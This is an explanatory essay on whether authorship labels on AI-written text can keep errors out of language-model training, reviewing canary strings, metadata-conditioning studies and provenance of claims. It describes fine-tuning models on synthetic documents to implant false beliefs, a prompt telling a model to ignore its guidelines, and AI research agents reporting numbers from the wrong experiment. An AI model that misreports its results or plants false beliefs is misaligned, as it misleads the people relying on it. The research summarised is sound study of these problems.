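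Anthropic gave the model extra training based on an earlier model's responses, which removed most of this behaviour. After small experiments, the company concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly. It now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. This is a rare documented case of published AI text changing a large commercial model, and a marker on the transcripts would have made them easy to exclude.

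Anthropic also reports acting on such markers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report released with the model, it says it dropped documents that contained canary strings, and sometimes whole collections of related documents. It also removed any document with at least five question-and-answer pairs that exactly matched its tests, and any document in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences matched a test.

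Filtering still let through some test material, including reworded questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, Claude calculated the fraction 27,903/32,768 and then had to add the numerator and denominator, which sum to 60,671. Claude instead gave 237, the correct answer to the original problem, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. Anthropic asks people to attach canary strings to both tests and models' responses to them.

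Other evidence makes it less clear how well canary strings work. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, as GPT-4 and two earlier Claude models could. It also reports that Dave Orr confirmed Google's decision not to filter on canary strings. Google searches for the test contents instead.

The post describes Google's approach as weaker because a search for known tests can miss a test that nobody thought to list, or a blog post in which a model works through the questions. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's approach was stronger because it is designed to find test questions whether or not anyone has added a string. The commenter would have preferred to use both methods, and the review *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* expresses the same preference.

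Using both methods seems clearly best, since each can find documents that the other misses. A model's ability to repeat the canary string is not good evidence that its developer trained on the tests, because the model could have learned the string from articles about canary strings. In Anthropic's case, this ability does suggest that the filter missed at least some documents, but public statements are not detailed enough to explain how.

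Google's alternative, searching a corpus for the test questions it already has, would be harder to apply to AI authorship because nobody has a list of all the text that chatbots have written. If developers ignored authorship labels, they would have to go back to guessing from the wording whether AI wrote a text. They have a stronger motive to act on these labels than on canary strings, because removing test questions can lower a model's published scores, while removing harmful text should make the model better.

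A marker that developers obey may also attract people who want to use it for other purposes. *Misusing the BIG-Bench canary string* (2024) describes putting the BIG-bench string on personal blogs as a request not to train on them. It suggests that developers are more likely to respect the string than other ways of opting out. The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Anthropic says its crawler respects these files "where appropriate".

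If developers removed everything with an AI label, a writer could keep her work out of training by falsely labelling it as AI-written. Suppose 5% of human pages carried a false AI label, and the filter otherwise caught 80% of AI text and wrongly removed 1% of human text. In the earlier example of 10,000 pages, the developer would lose about 325 more human pages. The AI share of the remaining pages would rise only from 9.8% to 10.3%, so the developer could easily overlook the loss.

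## Does a label protect a model that still trains on the labelled text?

On the evidence so far, a label probably does not protect a model from plausible false claims in the labelled text. Source labels can help a model keep different kinds of writing apart, and a model can learn to rely more on sources that have proved reliable. But in the experiments closest to this case, a large model absorbed plausible falsehoods even from documents that opened with a notice saying they were false.

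### The hope behind conditioning

In conditioning, the developer tags AI-written text with a label such as "written by AI" instead of removing it, so the training data keeps whatever is true and useful in that text. The model could then learn what AI-written pages tend to say without repeating it as its own answer.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which include both biographies and jokes about his surname. A reader can usually tell from the source which to take seriously, but ordinary training gives the model the text without the source.

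Suppose several pages in a corpus mention the Elmsby footbridge. After training, the model gives the correct date, 1847, with a probability of 90% after a "human" tag and 20% after an "AI" tag. A visitor's question has no tag, so the model's answer depends on how likely each kind of text seems:

P(1847) = P(1847 | human) × P(human) + P(1847 | AI) × P(AI).

If the model assigns a 24% chance that the question belongs to an AI-written text, the result is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.24, or about 73%. A model trained on the same pages without tags would learn roughly the same mixture. But if the developer adds the "human" tag to every question, the figure rises to 90%.

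That works only if the model has learned the right date from human-written pages. If the guesthouse page is the only one that mentions the bridge, the model has seen only the date 1874, always after an "AI" tag. It may well give that date after a "human" tag too. Developers normally want knowledge to carry over like this, because a model that could recall Wikipedia's facts only after a Wikipedia tag would be of little use. Conditioning protects against the error only if the model closely associates the claim with the tag.

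### Web addresses as tags

Gao and colleagues tested conditioning by training models from scratch, tagging each text with the web domain it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. In their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), each text begins with its tag for the first 90% of training. Training scores the model only on predicting the text, not the tag. For the last 10%, the "cooldown", the texts have no tags, so that the model learns to work without them.

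The researchers trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on ten sets of questions about general knowledge and common sense, usually after showing it five worked examples. The 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% after ordinary training on 160 billion tokens and 56.7% with MeCo. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo needed a third less data. MeCo improved the average at all four sizes, though each result comes from a single training run.

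The tags did not have to be meaningful, because the average was again 56.7% when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string. Grouping texts by source apparently helps the model, even if the tag doesn't show what kind of site they came from. An authorship label could therefore be an arbitrary code, as long as developers used it consistently. But the result also means that a higher score is not evidence that the model treats some sources as more trustworthy. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise what it learns better, without distinguishing sources by quality.

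Tags also gave some control over the finished model. On one set of common-sense questions, without worked examples, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely. This is the most encouraging evidence for authorship tags, especially as a way to preserve variety and avoid unwanted habits. If a model can write more like Wikipedia when prompted to, it can probably write more like a person, provided the corpus still contains enough human writing.

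None of these tests planted an error in one source to see whether it appeared in answers given under another source's tag. The cooldown would also cause a problem for a developer who used authorship tags. Without it, the average score on untagged questions fell to 50.3%, well below the score from ordinary training. But in the standard method the cooldown texts come from the same corpus, so the guesthouse page could appear there with no label. The developer could use only human-written text for the cooldown, but that would require removing the labelled AI text from a tenth of the training.

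### When tags make no difference

Two studies from 2025 found much narrower benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared three kinds of tag: a full web address, a score for educational quality, and a pair of categories for topic and format.

Only web addresses sped up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. The gain appeared mostly when five worked examples came before each question, where the model with address tags averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7%. Without examples, the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding the quality score to the address removed the benefit. The researchers also tried MeCo and got no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because they used a different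 corpus, model and testing program.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same basic set-up with more detailed tags, helps explain why the other tags failed. The original quality scores, rounded to whole numbers, had only three levels in this corpus. When the researchers kept another digit, the model again matched the ordinary one after 60 billion tokens. Detailed topic descriptions, written freely by another model, also helped, but tags chosen from 576 fixed combinations of topic and format did not.

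This is discouraging for a label limited to "human", "AI" or "both", which is as coarse as the three-level quality score. A more detailed label, naming the model that wrote the text or the site that published it, might do better. A coarse quality tag did help when the researchers put it after the text and trained the model to predict it. But the model couldn't use a tag in that position as a warning, because it would reach the tag only after predicting the whole text.

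The studies of training speed also don't directly measure how well authorship tags would keep errors out of a model. A label could reduce the influence of AI text without improving average test scores, or raise the scores while letting every error through. The studies do make it less likely that developers will adopt the tags just to improve training.

### When tags make the model worse

Conditioning can also weaken a model when nobody supplies the tag. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so that they knew exactly what each tag revealed. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two possible sets of rules at each level, making 32 possible grammars. A tag could reveal the choice at one, three or all five levels. They hid the tag in half of the training sentences.

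The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without a tag. The table shows how often each model completed the sentence grammatically.

| Levels revealed by the tag in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given | 50 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
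| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

When prompted with only five symbols, the models trained with the more detailed tags almost always failed. With 25 symbols, they did slightly better than the model trained without tags. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by dividing the task into working out which grammar a sentence follows and continuing the sentence under that grammar. A tag provides part of the information about the grammar, so the model gets less practice at working it out and more at continuing the sentence. When prompted without a tag, the model needs a longer prompt to recover the missing information.

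Many questions to chatbots are as short as "When did the Elmsby footbridge open?", which gives the model almost no indication of whether to continue like a local historian or like a tourist page written by a chatbot. A developer could avoid this problem by always adding a "human" tag to the question. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiment, the tagged models predicted text better when they had the tag at the time of use. Without it, their average prediction error was about the same as the untagged model's.

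A simple authorship label is most like the tag that reveals one two-way choice. That tag did almost no harm with short prompts and may have helped a little with long ones. The results are therefore more a warning against adding many detailed tags than against a plain "human" or "AI" label. But in the experiments on training speed, only detailed tags helped. Neither set of experiments shows how much detail is best for real text, and artificial grammars contain no facts.

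### Learning which sources to rely on

For a label to protect against false claims, the model would have to learn less from some texts than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that ordinary training can have this effect. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

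1. They gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained the model on definitions of these names and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings. After the "reliable" string, the definition agreed with the answers. If it said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". After the "unreliable" string, the definition disagreed with the answers.
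2. They trained the model on definitions of new names, with the same two strings but no questions or answers. They then asked it about the new names.

The model was more accurate on questions about names whose definitions had the reliable string. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the strings had no prior meaning, so the model must have learned how much to rely on each source in the first stage. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs. It also appeared in other models, though among the Pythia models it became noticeable only at about a billion parameters.

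Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on how training changes the parameters. A change that makes a definition more probable may or may not also make the matching answers more probable. After the first stage, changes from reliably tagged definitions pointed more in the same direction as changes from the matching questions and answers, so training on a new definition with that tag changed the model's answers more. They measured this difference in direction but did not establish its cause.

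Conditioning would need this mechanism, but several results limit what it could do for authorship labels. The model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions in the first stage, even though they made its answers slightly worse. The effect was weak in the one test on a language model trained from scratch, a tiny model learning about numbers between 0 and 99. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, they found that it had learned more from definitions with a completely new string than from those with the reliable one. They could not explain this.

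The gap also depends on how well the label predicts which statements are useful. When each string came before equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent definitions, the model treated the two strings alike. An "AI" label is a much weaker signal than the unreliable string was in the main experiment, because chatbots get most ordinary facts right and people also make mistakes. If 95% of claims in human text and 92% of claims in AI text were correct, training would do little to make a model treat the two labels differently.

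When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model had the opposite problem and relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. A model that relied this heavily on a "human" label would be more likely to learn the wrong date from the travel blog, which a person wrote after asking a chatbot, and less likely to learn the right date from the retired engineer's essay, which Claude redrafted.

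The model learned to detect agreement with other training text rather than truth. If ten AI-written pages repeat the 1874 date and only one human page gives 1847, the AI pages predict the rest of the corpus better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that a model could treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable because many texts support them. Higuchi and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in which a special token marking "junk" documents helped a model use its capacity more efficiently. But someone first had to know which documents were junk, and a developer can't learn that from an authorship label.

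### Documents that say they are false

A model might not need to learn the meaning of a label by trial and error if the label is in plain English. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this while studying how to implant false beliefs in models on purpose. Their basic method was as follows:

1. They took a false statement, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true.
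2. A language model used this account to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Each was about 500 tokens long.
3. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.
4. They asked the fine-tuned model about the subject, and another model judged whether its answers fitted the false version or the true one.

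They did this for 24 false statements in four groups. Some were "egregious", such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two groups were invented but conceivable events, one set from before the model's original training data ended and one from after.

The fine-tuned models usually applied the false statements in practical tasks, such as making a web page with a recipe, and in estimates about loosely related subjects. They also maintained most of the statements when another model disputed them over four turns, but abandoned the egregious ones more readily.

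In further tests, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document. The basic notice called the document "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts. Another called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

The basic and longer notices weakened belief in the egregious statements. For the other three groups, charts in the paper's appendix show little or no effect from any notice, including the most conspicuous. The result was similar when the researchers trained the model on conversations and put the notice in either the user's question or the model's reply.

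When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it picked out the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or absorbs the information despite it.

Either is possible because training adjusts the model to predict the text, whether or not the text is true. If a document has a notice at the top and gives 450°F in its third paragraph, training makes "450" more probable at that point. The parameters could change in a way that affects only documents with such a notice, but they don't have to. Raising the probability of 450°F in general also helps to predict the document, and the ordinary web pages in the mix were too varied to contradict it often. A false statement about gravity is harder to instill, since the model has already learned a great deal that conflicts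 with it.

### An instruction to pretend

One kind of notice did prevent the belief. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with a standing instruction to pretend that a false account was true. The instruction included the account and a statement that it was false. When the researchers removed the instruction and questioned the model, it no longer gave the false version.

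The instruction worked fully only in conversations. A similar one at the top of ordinary documents completely prevented belief in the egregious statements, but it didn't fully prevent the other beliefs. It also made the model less likely to choose the false account when shown both versions side by side.

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction gave the model a role to play, and that training therefore changed its behaviour in that role but not its normal answers. Another possible reason is that the model could answer from the false account in the instruction without storing anything new. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the false account but had little effect on plausible statements.

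The result suggests that labels would work better as instructions, such as "Continue this as a chatbot would", than as statements, such as "An AI wrote this". The instruction presents the text as somebody else's words, whereas a model can ignore the statement and still learn the rest of the document. But the instruction worked less well on text formatted as documents, which is how web pages enter a corpus. A model trained from scratch also can't follow the instruction at the start of training, because it hasn't yet learned to read instructions.

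### How close these tests come to an authorship label

A notice that a document is false is a much stronger warning than an authorship label, because "AI-written" leaves open whether the document's claims are true. If a model still learns a plausible claim as fact despite the notice, an authorship label seems unlikely to prevent that.

Slocum and colleagues also came close to testing an authorship label, though unintentionally. In their main experiments, every AI-written document began with the same short tag, and the ordinary web pages had none. They did not train the model to predict the tag, just as MeCo does not train models to predict web addresses. The tag made the model less likely to bring up the false subject in unrelated conversations, but the model still gave the false version when someone asked about the subject directly. A label of this kind may therefore limit how often AI-written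 material appears in a model's answers without changing what the model says when asked about the subject.

The original Llama model could often recognise machine-written documents without a notice. When the researchers asked it to rate how machine-written the documents looked, it rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with the notice, but it still learned from them. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them all, also had no clear effect on what the model believed. These results seem to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results, but their model had first seen thousands of examples in which one tag predicted the right answers and the other did not. Slocum and colleagues' model had no such practice with the notices.

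Because of that difference, labels may still work when a model is trained from scratch. A new model would be trained on billions of texts with authorship labels, and could learn how far to rely on each kind. Slocum and colleagues instead fine-tuned a finished model, which first encountered the notice in the fine-tuning documents. Their results show that understanding a warning is not enough, but they don't rule out that extensive training with labels would help.

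The amount of repetition was also very different from the web. The false beliefs typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, all supporting the same claim. The guesthouse page is a single document, and a model might learn nothing from it with or without a label. But the model already knew the usual baking temperature for cakes and had to unlearn it. It would know almost nothing about a footbridge in Elmsby, so it would learn the wrong date more easily.

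A limited search of the literature found no direct test of authorship tags in language-model training. The "authorship prediction" test in *Beyond URLs* instead measures whether a model's internal activity reveals which of 13 Guardian writers wrote an article. None of the conditioning experiments tested subliminal learning, in which traits pass between copies of the same model, so it is also unknown whether a tag would keep those traits contained.

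In a simple, direct test, researchers could plant a few hundred invented facts in a corpus, with some errors appearing only in AI-written pages and others contradicted by human pages. They could then train one model on the corpus without labels, one with accurate labels, and one with the AI pages removed. Asking all three about the planted facts, with and without a "human" tag on the question, would show how many errors the labels kept out of the answers, and how many true facts the model learned from AI pages and could still use after a "human" tag. Gao and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model would be a reasonable size to start with, but learned reliance on sources seems to grow with model size, so a negative result would need checking on a larger model.

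## What do accurate authorship labels leave unsolved about the evidence behind a text?

An accurate authorship label shows a developer who or what wrote a text, but not whether anything supports the text's claims. People publish errors too, and plenty of AI-written text is correct. Labels can still help with false claims by showing that several pages in agreement may all come from the same model.

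### The argument

The support for a claim is its upstream evidence, meaning the observations, data, documents or testimony on which it rests. For the opening date of the Elmsby footbridge, that would be the town's records. Several recent works each supply part of an argument that labels cannot stand in for such evidence:

1. An authorship label records only who produced the wording. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, make this point about watermarks, which identify the model behind a text and carry no information about its truth.
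2. The worth of a claim depends on its upstream evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks AI systems that write about science to connect every substantive statement to an identified source, and to check that the source supports that exact claim.
3. The evidence can be wrong or missing whoever wrote the text, and models may already have shaped it. *CrisisFake* (2026), which concerns AI text in social media posts about disasters, points out that a person can post a false rumour and an AI system can accurately restate an official warning. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) warns of mistaken claims that researchers repeat in publications, which then enter the training data of later models.
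4. A corpus with perfect labels can therefore still contain false and unsupported claims.

Germani and Spitale come closest to making the whole argument. They write that even perfect detection of AI text would not show whether a message is accurate, but they discuss people who read such text, not models that train on it.

False claims can remain even when authorship labels are accurate, and how many remain depends on how often people and models are wrong. At the earlier hypothetical rates, 95% of claims in human text and 92% of claims in AI text are correct. If AI text supplies 24% of the claims in a corpus of 10,000 claims, 380 false claims come from people and 192 from models. Removing all the AI text would leave two-thirds of the false claims and take out 2,208 true ones. The false share would fall only from 5.7% to 5.0%.

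The result would be very different for a subject on which models were much less accurate than people. If half of the AI claims were wrong, removing the AI text would eliminate about 76% of the false claims. Chatbots may well be that unreliable about footbridges in small towns, so the argument is weaker for the Elmsby page than for a page about a well-known bridge.

Training on human-written text doesn't guarantee a truthful model either. Taylor and colleagues (2022) trained Galactica, a model for scientific work, on about 48 million papers, reference works and related texts. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Galactica still made up references and produced false claims that sounded authoritative. A model can learn how scientists write without learning which statements are true, and authorship labels on its training data cannot correct that.

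### A nonsense phrase from before chatbots

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in 22 scientific papers by April 2025. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two unrelated accidents.

In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns. Digitisation decades later joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two papers from Iran. There it seems to have come from a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

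Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently filled in the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded from what is known about the models' training data that the phrase most likely reached them through Common Crawl.

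The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but because the prompts came from the affected papers, it doesn't show that a chatbot would use the phrase in an ordinary answer about microscopes. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when the web contained very little AI text. Even if every page had been accurately labeled, filtering out the AI-written ones would have removed almost nothing from GPT-3's corpus, and the phrase would have stayed.

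The correct label for the Iranian papers isn't obvious. If a translation program made the mistake, a strict label might read "both". But that label would also be correct for every paper the program translated well, so a developer could not use it to find the error.

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested a rival explanation to Retraction Watch (2025) in which AI text matters more. An AI model might have picked up the phrase from a scanned 1959 article and repeated it in generated text, which a network of fraudsters then plagiarised. This could be true of some later papers, and a label on the generated text might then have helped. It fits the first papers poorly, since they appeared before GPT-3, the earliest tested model that completed the phrase.

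The phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals. Elsevier at first defended its use in one paper, where the editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues.

A program called the Problematic Paper Screener now flags the phrase as a possible sign of AI text. That would be a bad guess about who wrote the 2017 paper, though the phrase is still a good reason to read it with suspicion. A developer could also delete every page containing the phrase, but that would remove the articles that explain the mistake. Either remedy works only after someone has noticed the error. The guesthouse page's date of 1874 looks like any other date, so no one would think to search for it.

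### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An accurately labeled document can also contain both true and false claims. AI research agents, programs that run experiments and write papers about them, are a good test because a model has written every paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked whether the numbers in such papers matched the agents' own records.

The papers came from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. Another AI model judged the 135 submissions, and only 21 passed its integrity check. Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes over the data) when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten runs when the agent had done nine. The judge found such mismatches between the paper and the code on 52%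 of the relevant criteria, but found results that the agent had written directly into its code on only 1%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and searched the agents' files for the source of each one. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, not results. The other 211 divided as follows.

| What the files contained | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The number, for the result the paper described | 158 |
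| The number, but for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| No source for the number | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had a real source, but the wrong one. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the method the new one was meant to improve on. Another paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier, but the matching 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The six numbers with no source may not have been invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

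After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were attributed to the wrong source. The 81% applies only to unsupported numbers, and 53 out of 211 is not a general error rate because the sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a source. Both people who classified the numbers belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study of a different benchmark by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which about 80% of the cases inspected had fabricated or invalid results. Misattribution may therefore be the main problem in some settings and not in others.

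Unsupported numbers are hard to detect even with the files at hand. Simply searching the files for a reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, because the number appeared in the wrong place. The researchers' own checker also compared the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correctly sourced. But it approved only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were correctly sourced too. A developer who discarded every number that failed this check would lose more good numbers than bad ones.

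A training corpus would normally contain the papers without the files. All 135 papers would carry the same accurate label, "AI", so a developer could not use it to tell the 158 supported numbers from the 53 others.

A label that named the agent would be more useful. The checker approved an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's astra-6 and 63% in papers by OpenAI's sol-5.6, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The OpenAI averages come from only four and seven papers, respectively, and the checker misses many well-sourced numbers, but the gap is large enough that a developer might reasonably weight the agents' papers differently. The agent's name still would not show which numbers in a paper were wrong.

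A text accurately labeled as human-written can still report unsound evidence. Nuijten and colleagues (2016), cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, examined roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers from 1985 to 2013. About half of the papers contained at least one result that was inconsistent with the other figures reported alongside it. People wrote those papers, so a filter that accepts text labeled as human-written would have accepted all of them.

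### What shaped a model's account of itself

When someone publishes a chatbot's statement that it is not conscious, an accurate label can identify the exact model but leaves open what led the model to produce the statement. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements back through the training data.

She used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small models whose developers have published versions saved at many points in training. She gave the same forty test items to 66 of these saved versions and to three later stages of OLMo 2, and collected about 90,000 continuations. She also counted relevant phrases in four collections of text. Two were huge corpora of the kind used for initial training. The other two were much smaller sets that OLMo's developers chose to turn the model into a chatbot, one made up of example conversations and the other of pairs of better and worse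 answers.

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus of 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's corpus, compared with about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations and 4,907 in the pairs of answers.

The models' behaviour changed at the same point. Šekrst measured how likely OLMo was to continue the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability was 0.13% after initial training on four trillion tokens, and 24.6% after training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations. Further training on the pairs of answers made the model less likely to claim consciousness when asked directly.

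Šekrst had expected OLMo to pick up the denial from chatbot transcripts in its web text, but it did not, so this case is poor evidence that such statements spread through the web. It does show how little an accurate authorship label reveals about a statement's origin. The label would name OLMo 2, but the denial came from conversations that people had selected for training.

The finished model's answers also depended heavily on the request. Šekrst sampled 25 answers to each of these:

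| Request | Denied being conscious | Claimed to be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 | 2 |
| The same question, demanding one word and no hedging | 15 | 9 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 6 | 19 |

When she asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with riverside walks and jogs through a park. Publishing one of these entries without the request would leave out much of what explains it. The transcripts about Jones Foods that confused an early version of Claude Opus 4 had also lost their instructions.

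Under the standard Šekrst takes from the philosophy of testimony, a statement is evidence about a speaker's inner state only if it refers to that speaker and the state helped produce it. She compares a statement that fails this standard to a tape of someone saying that it is raining. The words may have been true when they were recorded, but they aren't evidence about today's weather. By this standard, a model's trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

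She finds that nobody has shown a connection between the models' answers and any inner states. She does not conclude that the models have no such states, or that the states never influence their answers. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports vary with what they feel, such as the effects of stronger or weaker stimuli.

The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Šekrst cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who inserted known concepts into the internal activity of much larger Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Under favourable conditions, the models reported the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports. This is limited evidence that some self-reports depend on an internal state. Lindsey obtained it by changing the state and observing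 whether the report changed, and a label on a published answer could not replace that test.

### Labels mistaken for verdicts on accuracy

Labels can do some harm if people take them as judgements about truth. Germani and Spitale argue that a visible "AI-generated" label encourages readers to distrust accurate text and to be less careful when they see no label. They write that deception depends on intent, not on the tool. People can lie without AI, and a chatbot can produce sound health information.

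*CrisisFake* gives an example with more at stake. Someone caught in a disaster may use a chatbot to translate a message or correct its grammar. If a relief organisation's software rejected posts with an AI label, it would discard a genuine report but accept any rumour that a person had typed.

Germani and Spitale would prefer a short statement of how the writer used AI and who checked the result. In response to the objection that labels deter deception, they accept that labels may discourage careless misuse, but think the harm to honest users and the false confidence in unlabelled text outweigh this benefit. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment on how readers respond to labels.

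If AI text on a subject is wrong more often than human text, a text's origin is evidence about its accuracy, just as a newspaper's record of corrections is evidence about its next article. The claim that synthetic origin "says nothing" about accuracy therefore goes too far. But origin is evidence about a group of texts, and it is often weak evidence about any one of them.

*CANONIC* (2026) goes further, arguing that we should check whether each claim traces back to recorded evidence and that asking whether AI wrote the text is the wrong question. The paper also promotes its own system for keeping such records. Checking the evidence is the right approach to false claims, but developers also ask who wrote a text so they can preserve variety in training data and avoid unwanted traits.

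Developers can misread labels, as readers do. Giving human writing extra weight in training can help preserve variety, but a developer who treats that weight as a sign of accuracy will give the nonsense phrase in the 2017 paper more influence on the model.

### Five witnesses or one

Authorship can still matter to the evidence, because it can show that many texts are not independent sources. Five local historians who each consulted the records and found the same date would strongly support it, while five pages from one chatbot giving that date might be no better evidence than one page.

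Suppose a developer starts by giving the date 1874 a 20% chance of being right, and that a page is three times as likely to give this date if it is correct as if it is wrong. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each independent page multiplies the odds by 3, so after n pages

odds = 0.25 × 3ⁿ, and probability = odds / (1 + odds).

If the five pages are independent, the odds that the date is right are 0.25 × 243, or 60.75, which is a probability of 98%. If the pages are copies of one report, the last four add no evidence, so the odds are 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

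Training a language model involves no such calculation, so each repetition of "1874" tends to make the model more likely to produce it, whether or not the repetition is independent. Developers remove exact duplicates to limit this effect, but that doesn't catch a chatbot's answer when it is worded differently each time.

Even a suspicion of copying should matter a great deal. Let each page have a 60% chance of giving the date 1874 if it is correct and a 20% chance if it is wrong, which keeps the ratio at three. If there is a 10% chance that all five pages share one source, the calculation becomes:

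- If 1874 is correct, the chance that all five pages give it is 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.130.
- If 1874 is wrong, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.020.

The five pages then multiply the odds by about 6.4 instead of 243, and the probability that the date is right is 62%. With a 50% chance of a shared source, that probability is 46%, barely higher than with a single page. Five independent pages would rarely agree on a wrong date, so if the date is wrong, copying is by far the most likely reason they agree.

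This advantage of labels is greatest when they name the model. A developer who saw the same model's name on five pages about Elmsby would have a reason to count them as closer to one page than to five, though the labels wouldn't show whether the date was right.

### When labels miscount the witnesses

The reply fails when a page's labelled author is not the source of its claim. Suppose three of the five pages are guesthouse websites with text from the same chatbot, and the other two are travel blogs that visitors wrote themselves. A developer who relied on accurate labels would count one model and two people as three independent sources, which gives the date an 87% chance of being right. If both visitors had asked that chatbot for the date, there would be only one source and the chance would be 43%. The labels would have lowered the developer's estimate from 98%, the figure for five independent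 sources, to 87%, which is about a fifth of the correction needed.

The "human" labels on the travel blogs lead to the miscount even though they are accurate. Better labelling therefore can't correct it, although it could in principle correct a backdated or falsely declared post.

A shared label can also lead to the opposite mistake, counting independent evidence as one source. Five website owners might give the same chatbot five different documents to summarise: the council's minutes, a newspaper report from the time, the builder's accounts, an engineer's survey and a photograph with a date on the back. If the summaries were accurate, the pages would be five independent pieces of evidence, all labelled with the same model's name. Counting them as one would discard most of that evidence and lower the probability from 98% to 43%.

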